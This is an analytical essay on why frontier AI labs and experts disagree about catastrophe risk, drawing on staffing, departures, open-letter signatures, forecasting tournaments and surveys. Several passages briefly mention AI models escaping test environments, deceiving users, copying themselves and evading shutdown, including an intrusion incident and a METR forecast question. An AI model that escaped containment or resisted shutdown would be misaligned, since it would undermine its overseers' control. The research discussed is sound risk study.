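If the least worried of five laboratories were in front, that would be fairly weak evidence, because it would happen one time in five by chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 5. Somebody who had thought it 10% likely that the least worried laboratory always leads should raise that estimate to 36%. Later model generations would add little evidence if the same company stayed ahead for the same reasons.

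The estimates would also have to date from before the developer took the lead. A leader might become less worried because his company is succeeding, or because several of its releases have passed without disaster. For instance, anyone who ranked OpenAI by Altman's latest remarks would class it among the less worried developers, although it had a founder who was alarmed about the risk when the company began.

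Laboratories could produce better evidence by forecasting outcomes they can check. Before each release, several could privately record how often they expect their model to break out of its test environment, deceive its users or attack other systems. If optimism puts laboratories in front, the leader's forecasts should turn out too low more often than its rivals', just as the oil company that wins an auction finds less oil than its geologists predicted. This would test judgement about ordinary failures, and a laboratory could predict those well and still be wrong about catastrophe.

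Researchers could run a fuller test by asking people who turned down a chance to found, fund or run a frontier laboratory how likely they thought a catastrophe was when they declined, and comparing their answers with what the eventual leaders believed at the time. If those who declined were no more worried than those who accepted, selection by optimism would be a poor explanation of who leads AI development.

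## How founding, hiring and departures fix a laboratory's view

When someone turns down a job at a frontier laboratory because the work frightens them, the job goes to someone less frightened. Selection of this kind may affect which laboratory leads, and it can also affect opinion inside each one. A company's typical view of the danger can change a lot without anyone changing their mind, or stay the same after nearly all its staff have been replaced. Sociologists, psychologists and economists have worked out how this happens in ordinary organizations. No AI laboratory has published a record of its staff's opinions over several years, so the evidence that it happens there comes from public statements and departures.

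### Founders' beliefs become rules

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organizations keep features of the period in which they began, long after the original reasons for them have gone. These features may last because they still work best, because tradition and vested interests protect them, or because nothing better is competing with them.

In a Stanford study that began in the mid-1990s, James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton followed nearly 200 young technology firms in Silicon Valley. They asked how each founder had first imagined the firm, including whether people would stay for loyalty, interesting work or pay. Firms whose founders had wanted a bureaucracy later employed more managers than similar firms whose founders had wanted a close-knit community. When firms switched from one model to another, more people quit, especially those who had been there longest.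 The study looked at how firms managed people rather than what they believed about danger, but it suggests that a laboratory that moves away from its founding purpose may first lose the people who joined for that purpose.

Anthropic's voting rules protect its founders' influence over the company. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the seven founders jointly own one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and any four of them can decide an ordinary question. Each can dispose of 98% of the stock they hold at the listing before losing their say. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

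A laboratory's policies can change while its founders remain in charge. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy that had applied regardless of what its rivals did, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports. Mowshowitz finds that the company's filing for its stock market listing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down. But the wording of a company's filing is weak evidence of what its leaders believe.

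### Who joins and who leaves

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider described a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organizations that seem to suit them, organizations hire applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Over time the people who remain become more alike. Schneider warned that such an organization may struggle to adapt when its surroundings change.

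Even a modest difference in how fast people leave can matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a laboratory's staff are worried about catastrophe. Each year 20% of the worried and 10% of the others leave, and the company replaces them with people who match those who remain. The odds that a randomly chosen employee is worried then shrink by a factor of 0.8/0.9 every year. After *t* years, the share who are worried is

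(8/9)ᵗ / [1 + (8/9)ᵗ].

After four years this is 38%, although nobody has changed their mind. The last column of the table shows the result if half of all replacements are worried instead.

| Years | Worried, if replacements match those who remain | Worried, if half of replacements are worried |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 38% | 42% |
| 10 | 24% | 37% |
| Eventually | 0% | 33% |

Hiring therefore decides whether the drift ever stops, and in a fast-growing company it can outweigh departures. If the same laboratory lost nobody but doubled in size in a year, and only a quarter of the newcomers were worried, the worried share would fall to 38%. Anthropic has grown faster than this, from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports from the same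 filing. At least 82% of its staff had joined in the previous 21 months, so what they believed when they arrived matters much more than who left.

The economist Eric Van den Steen explained why managers may hire people who agree with them even when they want only competence. In a 2005 model, a manager with a strong view of the right course attracts employees who share it. In 2010 he added that people prefer colleagues who share their beliefs because they expect such colleagues to make the right decisions. Suppose a laboratory head thinks releasing quickly is right 80% of the time. A deputy who always favours release will seem right to that head 80% of the time, and one who always favours delay only 20%. A head with the opposite view would rank the two deputies the other way round, and neither head would think of this as hiring for ideology.

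Van den Steen's second mechanism is shared experience. Two new colleagues might disagree about how often a model misbehaves in tests. One expects it in 10% of tests and the other in 90%, and each holds that view about as firmly as if they had seen ten tests. If they then watch 90 tests together and the model misbehaves in 30, their estimates move to 31% and 39%. If two people at a rival laboratory start with the same two views but see misbehaviour in only 5 of 90 tests, they end at 6% and 14%. Shared experience has brought colleagues closer to agreement while moving the two laboratories apart, but it can do this only for failures frequent enough to be counted.

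### What the founders believed

DeepMind's founders took the danger seriously from the beginning. In 2011, a year after he helped start the company, Shane Legg told an interviewer that the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and that nobody had a good estimate. Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014. Hassabis now says that the risk is real but precise percentages are nonsense, which is close to what Legg said in 2011.

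OpenAI announced in December 2015 that it would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, free from any need to make money for investors. Its 2018 charter promised that if a safety-minded project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI has since changed its structure more than once. The OpenAI Foundation says that under the latest version, from October 2025, it controls a for-profit company and holds a large stake in it. OpenAI still says publicly that AI could be very dangerous, but it has dropped its founding belief that profit should play no part.

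Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and they feared the technology but saw a reason to build it. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in 2023, the company argued that safety research needs access to the most capable models, and it left open whether alignment would prove easy or nearly impossible. Musk, who was worried about AI in general, founded xAI the same year. He was hopeful about his own design because he thought an AI built to be as curious as possible would want to keep humanity, since people are interesting.

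Meta's AI group is the exception. Facebook started it in 2013 to do open research under LeCun, who has dismissed the takeover risk for years. It is also the clearest case of a founding view losing influence, because LeCun left at the end of 2025. By July 2026 the company's chief AI scientist was Shengjia Zhao, formerly of OpenAI. Zhao signed a public letter with a comment about "unprecedented social and safety risks", which akrolsmir reproduced in *Pacing the Frontier*. Meta's scientific leadership had become more worried without either man changing his mind. Zuckerberg stayed, and two months later he still saw little need for a coordinated slowdown.

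### How splits sorted people

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders left OpenAI in 2020, according to Palazzolo's chart of the company's leadership, *Anthropic*. Contrary Research lists two of them as OpenAI vice-presidents, Dario Amodei for research and his sister Daniela for safety and policy. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, writes that the founders thought OpenAI "too blasé about safety". Dario Amodei said on a podcast in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that people who disagree should pursue their own. This is close to Van den Steen's account, in which people sort themselves by their view of the right course. A split of this kind can leave both companies more united.

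A second wave of departures came in 2024. The year before, OpenAI had set up a team to work out how to control superintelligence, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Both left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products, then joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also resigned, told Fortune that August that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of AGI had gone. He was hardly neutral, but if he was right, they were leaving much faster than the worried staff in the invented example. They were a small part of OpenAI's workforce, so their leaving would barely have changed the average employee's view, but it would have left the company with far fewer people whose job was to raise the alarm.

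Outsiders probably heard only some of the reasons people left. In an open letter in June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Such agreements hide some departures over safety. News coverage creates the opposite bias, because a researcher who resigns with a warning gets far more attention than one who leaves for better pay.

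### The resignations of 2026

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, where he led a team researching safeguards. His letter warned of a world in peril from several connected crises, including AI, and said that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He also wanted to study poetry. Business Today oversimplifies by grouping his resignation with Jacob Coxon's seven months later as having "similar reasons".

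Coxon gave more specific reasons when he quit Anthropic in September. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but believed they had to develop advanced AI first because no rival would be as responsible. His comparison fits the two companies' histories, but he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise on safety but feared what competition would make it do later.

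Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment researcher who puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, agreed with Coxon in a reply quoted by The Next Web, but stayed at the company. He said Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

So Coxon's departure is poor evidence that staff stay or leave according to how great they think the danger is. He and Hubinger largely agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether a worried person does more good inside the company or outside it. A laboratory that loses people over this disagreement can still have a very worried staff, but those who remain will increasingly be people who think building the technology is the best response to the danger.

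Others left over different disagreements. LeCun left largely because he thinks large language models are a dead end and wanted to build a different kind of system. Leike left over how OpenAI divided its attention and computing power. Money, exhaustion or a better offer can also lead people to leave, and the value of unsold shares affects when they go. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement over safety at a frontier laboratory since 2023. Five events among companies with thousands of employees are too few to show whether worried staff leave faster.

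An employee's reason for leaving matters less for the company's overall view than for judging the employee. If the people who leave are more worried about catastrophe than average, the average level of concern among those who stay falls, whether people quit in protest or for unrelated reasons.

### A critic on the board

People who leave a laboratory can also return. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, then left and founded a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. In September 2026 he became a director of the OpenAI Foundation and joined the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI. The Foundation said its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports that the committee has final authority over releases, and that Christiano thinks the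 industry, OpenAI included, is not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

This appointment suggests that OpenAI does not hire only people who agree with it. The company had made similar appointments before. In 2021, soon after Anthropic's founders had left, OpenAI appointed the policy researcher Helen Toner to its board, and co-founder Greg Brockman praised her thinking about long-term risks (OpenAI, 2021). In 2024 it added Zico Kolter, whose work at Carnegie Mellon University focuses, according to OpenAI, on AI safety and robustness.

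Board appointments differ from staff hiring, however. A company may want a critic on its board because regulators expect it, because a respected name reassures the public, or because its leaders have become more worried. The Foundation linked Christiano's appointment to commitments it had made after reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. He is a non-voting observer on the for-profit company's board. A critic can also lose a board seat, as Toner did in November 2023 after she and other directors tried and failed to remove Altman.

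### Counting signatures

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on 28 July 2026, allows a rough comparison of opinion across companies. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. akrolsmir counted 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous. By that evening, 546 signatures had come from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, according to Andrew Trask's figures, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The total later passed 1,300.

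Trask divided these by the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. Other estimates of staff numbers are quite different. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* put Anthropic at 4,747 in June, and Fortune (2026) cited about 4,500 in March for OpenAI, which then planned to reach 8,000.

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
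| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 (LinkedIn) | 9.8% |
| Anthropic | 546 | 4,747 (Revelio Labs) | 11.5% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 (LinkedIn) | 3.3% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 4,500 (Fortune) | 7.8% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 (LinkedIn) | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's on the LinkedIn figures, and about one and a half times as likely on the others. The size of the gap depends on staff counts, which Epoch AI warns appear sporadically and are hard to verify. Google's share is even less certain, because its signers included people from other parts of the company, such as its cloud business. Meta's 62 signatures can't be turned into a share without knowing how many people work on AI there. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was missing. That might reflect its staff's opinions, or perhaps the organisers knew fewer people there.

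The order matches the companies' founding views, and the laboratory that broke away over safety ranks first. People joining companies whose views they already hold would help produce this order. Leike signed as an Anthropic employee, so his move from OpenAI raised Anthropic's share and lowered OpenAI's without any change in his opinions.

But a signature is weak evidence of how worried someone is. The signatories asked for the means to slow down rather than a slowdown, and the letter never mentioned extinction. In comments that akrolsmir copied, an Anthropic manager called building uncontrolled smarter-than-human machines "insane and suicidal", whereas a data scientist at Meta thought good outcomes most likely. Danny Sawyer, a Google researcher, thought pacing could do more harm than good but wanted it planned properly if it had to happen. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international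 coordination to pace automated research* also noted these disagreements. People have signed broad statements before without sharing the fears behind them. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* points out that LeCun agreed to the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 although he was sceptical of existential risk.

Employers' attitudes also matter. Amodei signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff at both companies could therefore sign without defying their employer, and some may have signed because their managers had. The letter alone can't rule out that the two workforces were equally worried. If half the staff at each company were worried, and a fifth of the worried signed at Anthropic but only a fifteenth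 at OpenAI, then 10% and 3.3% of staff would have signed, almost exactly the shares Trask found.

Coxon, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, all signed. Nolan reports that in September Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Departures of worried staff would not produce that pattern. In the worked example, long-serving staff are as worried as new recruits if replacements match those who remain, and less worried if half of the replacements are worried. If Marks is right, the pattern must have another cause. Senior people may see more alarming evidence, or early recruits may have joined because they were worried while the thousands who followed came for other reasons.

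## Different priors, different evidence or different incentives

Signatures and resignations show that opinion differs between laboratories, but they don't explain why one person puts the danger at 25% and another, with much the same information, puts it at 1%. The two may have started from different priors, one may have evidence that the other lacks, or their incentives may have affected what they believe or are willing to say. These explanations lead to different predictions, and researchers have tested some of them, though mostly on people who don't run AI companies.

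### What each explanation predicts

| What differs | If people pool their evidence | If someone's stake changes | Private and public estimates | People without a stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priors | The gap remains | No change | The same | Disagree as much |
| Evidence | The gap closes | No change, unless a new job brings new evidence | The same, unless the evidence is secret | Disagree less, since they all rely on public evidence |
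| Incentives, which bend beliefs | The gap mostly remains | Beliefs drift towards the new interest | The same | Disagree less |
| Incentives, which bend statements | Private estimates converge, public ones may not | Statements change quickly | Different | Disagree less |

Priors here include assumptions about what evidence means, such as whether a dangerous model would behave well during testing. Incentives have two rows because a leader with a motivated belief is sincere and would give the same estimate in private, while a leader protecting his reputation might give a different one. Each row describes a pure case, but a real leader could fit all four.

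### The forecasting tournament

Researchers have mostly tested the predictions about pooled evidence. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. They estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100, explained their reasoning to one another, and could earn money by being persuasive.

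The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion. The participants had exchanged millions of words by then (Karger et al., 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*).

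Under the agreement theorem, honest people who share a prior and differ only in their evidence should have moved much closer together during the tournament. The two groups did not, which is evidence against the idea that they disagreed only because they knew different things. But the tournament pooled their evidence rather badly. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten what he had been thinking. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

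The participants' answers on other dangers suggest that the disagreement comes from different priors. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war. In the announcement, the two groups are furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but the gap is measured in percentage points. Another commenter gives figures for extinction by nuclear war of 0.55% for experts on that subject and 0.074% for superforecasters. As a ratio, the experts' estimate is about seven times as high, compared with eight times for AI. A stake in AI can hardly explain such a similar disagreement about nuclear war. Perhaps people choose to study a danger because they already fear it.

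Karger and colleagues suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and could do so more freely on questions that nobody would settle for decades. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Both findings fit biased assimilation. The forecasts could also come from people who sincerely expect AI to be harmless until it becomes very capable, but that expectation wouldn't explain why they misjudged other people's views.

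### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for worrying about AI. To test this, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, a mix of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field well. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked both groups for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years.

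The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum, and held moderated video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
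|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |

Measured in odds, the concerned group's median estimate was about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Even this modest convergence owed little to the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said the reason was how governments and the public had reacted to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a public statement by leading figures, presumably the one-sentence extinction warning of May 2023. Only one of the six cited a point about the evidence, the rate at which other species had died out after humans arose. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

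So a lack of engagement probably doesn't explain the gap. The study can't show how common such a gap is, though, because the organisers picked people who already disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, also recommended some of the concerned participants.

### What would have changed their minds

The participants looked for events that would move their estimates if they happened by 2030. For 37 candidate questions they estimated how likely the event was and what they would think of the catastrophe risk if it happened. The table gives each group's median answers for seven of them. (Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may come from different people.)

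| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
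| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| AI deliberately sways a democratic election by itself | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1% |
| American economic growth averages 4% or more | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

The two groups start from different estimates and also interpret evidence differently. An accepted solution to alignment would lower the concerned group's median estimate from 25% to 2%, dividing the odds by about 16, but would not change the sceptics' estimate. The sceptics would respond to demonstrations instead. If METR found that models could survive and spread by themselves, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

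Knowing the answer to the METR question would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, yet it was one of the best questions anyone found. The gap narrows so little partly because someone's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates he might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't, without contradicting himself, see more than a 10% chance that he will later put it at 1%.

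Of the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like them had changed their minds. The concerned group would take a shift among alignment researchers very seriously, and the sceptics would ignore it. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people expect those they trust to change their minds only when they learn something new and surprising. If laboratory leaders think the same way, a warning from a respected peer would influence them more than the same warning from an outsider, whatever the evidence for it.

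The individual figures are unstable. The concerned group's median probability that AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030 was 37% when participants had ten minutes to answer, and 17% when they had about an hour and a revised question. It would be worth asking the same 22 people again after the Hugging Face intrusion, since escaping from a test environment and gaining access to other computers is part of what the METR question describes.

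### Facts, forecasts and starting points

The groups were much closer on some questions about the long run. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40% to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450.

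Much of the gap is therefore about timing, but the sceptics also doubted that an advanced AI could easily kill everybody, and they expected society to respond better to early danger. Rosenberg and colleagues found that these answers reflected differences in outlook that go beyond AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. These differences in priors closely match the earlier example, in which one leader reasoned from past technologies and another from past species.

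*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reached a similar answer by a very different method. It used several language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and their supporting premises. The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and the rest neutral. When the models paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37% of the pairs about AI's effect on jobs.

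The opposing sides disagreed about what would happen and about cause and effect, but rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun, for instance, argued that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible in the long run, argued that an existential failure leaves no second chance. Both accepted much the same account of current technology and considered human extinction unacceptable.

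This makes it unlikely that differences in public evidence explain what the guests said, but incentives still could. Someone who wants to believe his work is safe will find it easier to adopt a convenient forecast than to deny a published test result, so motivated beliefs would also show up as disagreements about the future. Koçak and colleagues analysed only what people said and make no claim about why. The models also had to infer at least one unstated premise for about three-quarters of the conclusions, although two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers.

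### Surveys of experts

If commercial stakes drove the disagreement, people who work in the industry should be less worried about catastrophe than academics with similar training. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The results allow a rough comparison of the two groups.

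| Statement | Industry | Academia | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |

Industry respondents were slightly less worried than academics on three of these statements and slightly more worried on the one about turning AIs off. Both groups were much less worried than the safety researchers. Safety researchers' jobs exist because of the danger, which could give them an incentive to estimate it higher, but people who were already worried are also the most likely to choose such work. The groups are too small to support much more than this. About one in six respondents worked in industry, not necessarily at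 frontier laboratories. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them answered these questions. Nine in ten of the people Field invited did not respond.

Field found that the least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the theory that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being switched off. He concludes that advocates of AI safety should begin by explaining such concepts. That may not change many minds, since the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration studied the same ideas for weeks and hardly changed their views. People who are already worried presumably read more about the danger, which would produce the same correlation.

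Anonymity makes it harder for reputational herding to affect people's answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise. Late in 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. Assuming that organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts on average gave dangerous capabilities, such as deception and the ability to design weapons, a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of 10% or more.

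These figures sound gloomier than most laboratory leaders do, but they cover events far smaller than extinction. The study counted a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. It also didn't compare experts' anonymous answers with their public statements, so it can't show that anonymity made anyone franker. The average of 21.5% doesn't show agreement either, because a panel split evenly between 1% and 42% would produce the same number.

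The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel could eventually test whether estimates converge as public evidence accumulates. *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey in which the institute repeatedly questions AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. In early results, the experts expected major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast they would come. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked in the ninth round how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The forecasts that Harford quotes seem to be answers to this question.

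Some of the spread in any survey comes from how people turn a feeling into a number. A commenter on the tournament's announcement pointed out that the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. Experts' answers probably depend less on the wording, since many already had a figure in mind.

### Whether such disagreements are honest

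Cowen and Hanson would not accept different priors as an innocent explanation for disagreement. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, they argue that the agreement theorem's conclusion holds under many changes to its assumptions. They think people's constant disagreement comes partly from random influences on belief, and otherwise from each person's prior belief that he reasons better than others. People criticise this self-favouring in others, so their disagreements are dishonest by their own standards, even if nobody is lying or aware of the bias.

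The adversarial collaboration fits this account rather well, because each group trusted people like themselves. But such trust could be justified, since superforecasters can point to their record and alignment researchers to their knowledge of the subject. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, on subjects from renewable energy to AI benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall, which weakens both groups' claims.

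Neither group therefore had much reason to dismiss the other, at least on near-term questions. Skill at those may not carry over to predicting extinction by 2100, so each group can still claim that its own strengths matter more. I find this defence weak when both groups use it, but that doesn't mean they should settle on an estimate halfway between their own.

Cowen and Hanson's argument also shows that incentives include more than money. An outside forecaster with no commercial stake may still enjoy being the person who saw the danger first, or the one who stayed calm, and this could influence the estimate. One commenter on the tournament suspected that dividing people into teams had made them stubborn.

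### From outsiders to developers

Forecasters with nothing to gain from AI sales disagree at least as much as the heads of laboratories seem to. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' risk estimates alone ranged from 0.0001% to 2%. People can therefore disagree widely about catastrophe without commercial incentives, though such incentives may still have a large effect inside a laboratory.

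Incentives could bias every leader without adding to the disagreement. Suppose two leaders would put the risk at 40% and 5.8% if they owned no shares, and that owning shares halves the odds each assigns, which lowers their estimates to 25% and 3%. The first leader's odds are about 11 times the second's with or without the shares, so a study of why they disagree would not detect the incentive, although it lowered both estimates. Detecting a shared bias would require comparing the level of developers' estimates with that of equally informed people who own no shares.

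None of the results above isolates staff at frontier laboratories, and the evidence about individual leaders is mostly anecdotal. LeCun was just as dismissive of the takeover risk after he left Meta, and Christiano was still pessimistic when he joined OpenAI's board. Their views look more like stable priors than responses to incentives, but LeCun moved to another AI company and Christiano had only just been appointed. The people who resigned in 2026 were freer to speak once they had left, so their statements don't show whether they had changed their minds or were just being more candid.

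One small sign that public and private opinion differ is that nearly a quarter of the first people to sign the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development did so anonymously, although most of their employers had endorsed it. Some of them presumably hold views they would not express under their own names. An anonymous survey of laboratory staff would be stronger evidence if it covered the same event and period as their leaders' public estimates. Dated internal documents could show whether a leader's private estimate matched the public one at the time.

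### Why the causes are hard to separate

Even good data on developers might mislead, because incentives affect what evidence a company has. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A safety test raises an alarm 75% of the time if the model is dangerous and 25% of the time if it is harmless. His staff want to release the model, so they run the test up to three times and show him only the first clean result. He assumes they ran it once and lowers his estimate to 3.6%. But a dangerous model has a 58% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, and a harmless one has a 98% chance, so he should have lowered his estimate only to 6.1%. If the clean result came after two alarms and he saw all three results, he should raise his estimate to 25%.

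This leader believes what he says and reads evidence without bias. If he and a more worried rival exchanged results, their views would move closer together, so according to the table of predictions, they disagreed because they had different evidence. But their evidence differed because his staff had an incentive to keep testing until they got the answer they wanted. A company can also skew its evidence without hiding anything, by paying for tests of ordinary misuse and never testing for deception.

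Hiring can make the effect of incentives look like a difference in priors. A laboratory that wants to release quickly may choose people who were unworried about AI long before they owned any of its shares. Their risk estimates would not change when they joined, so a before-and-after comparison would find no effect of money, even though the company's interests had determined whose priors counted. The same problem arises with the securitization managers who bought houses before the crash, since their firms may have hired them because they were already optimistic about housing.

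Joining a laboratory also changes a person's incentives and evidence together, because a new employee gains shares and sees unpublished test results in the same month. If her estimate of catastrophe risk then falls, either the shares or the results may be the cause. Random assignment solved this problem in the experiment where students argued over a motorcycle accident, but laboratories will not hire people at random.

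The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 offer a partial substitute. They should see much of what employees see without owning shares. Each could record an estimate of catastrophe risk on arrival and another six months later, and staff in comparable jobs could do the same anonymously. If the evaluators' estimates moved to where the staff's already were, unpublished evidence would most likely explain the original gap. If the gap remained after both groups had read the same records, the cause would more likely be priors or incentives. Comparing staff who hold very different amounts of stock could then help separate those two causes, provided they had given estimates before they were hired. Someone other than the laboratories would have to choose the evaluators, and the evaluators' future access could not depend on their answers.
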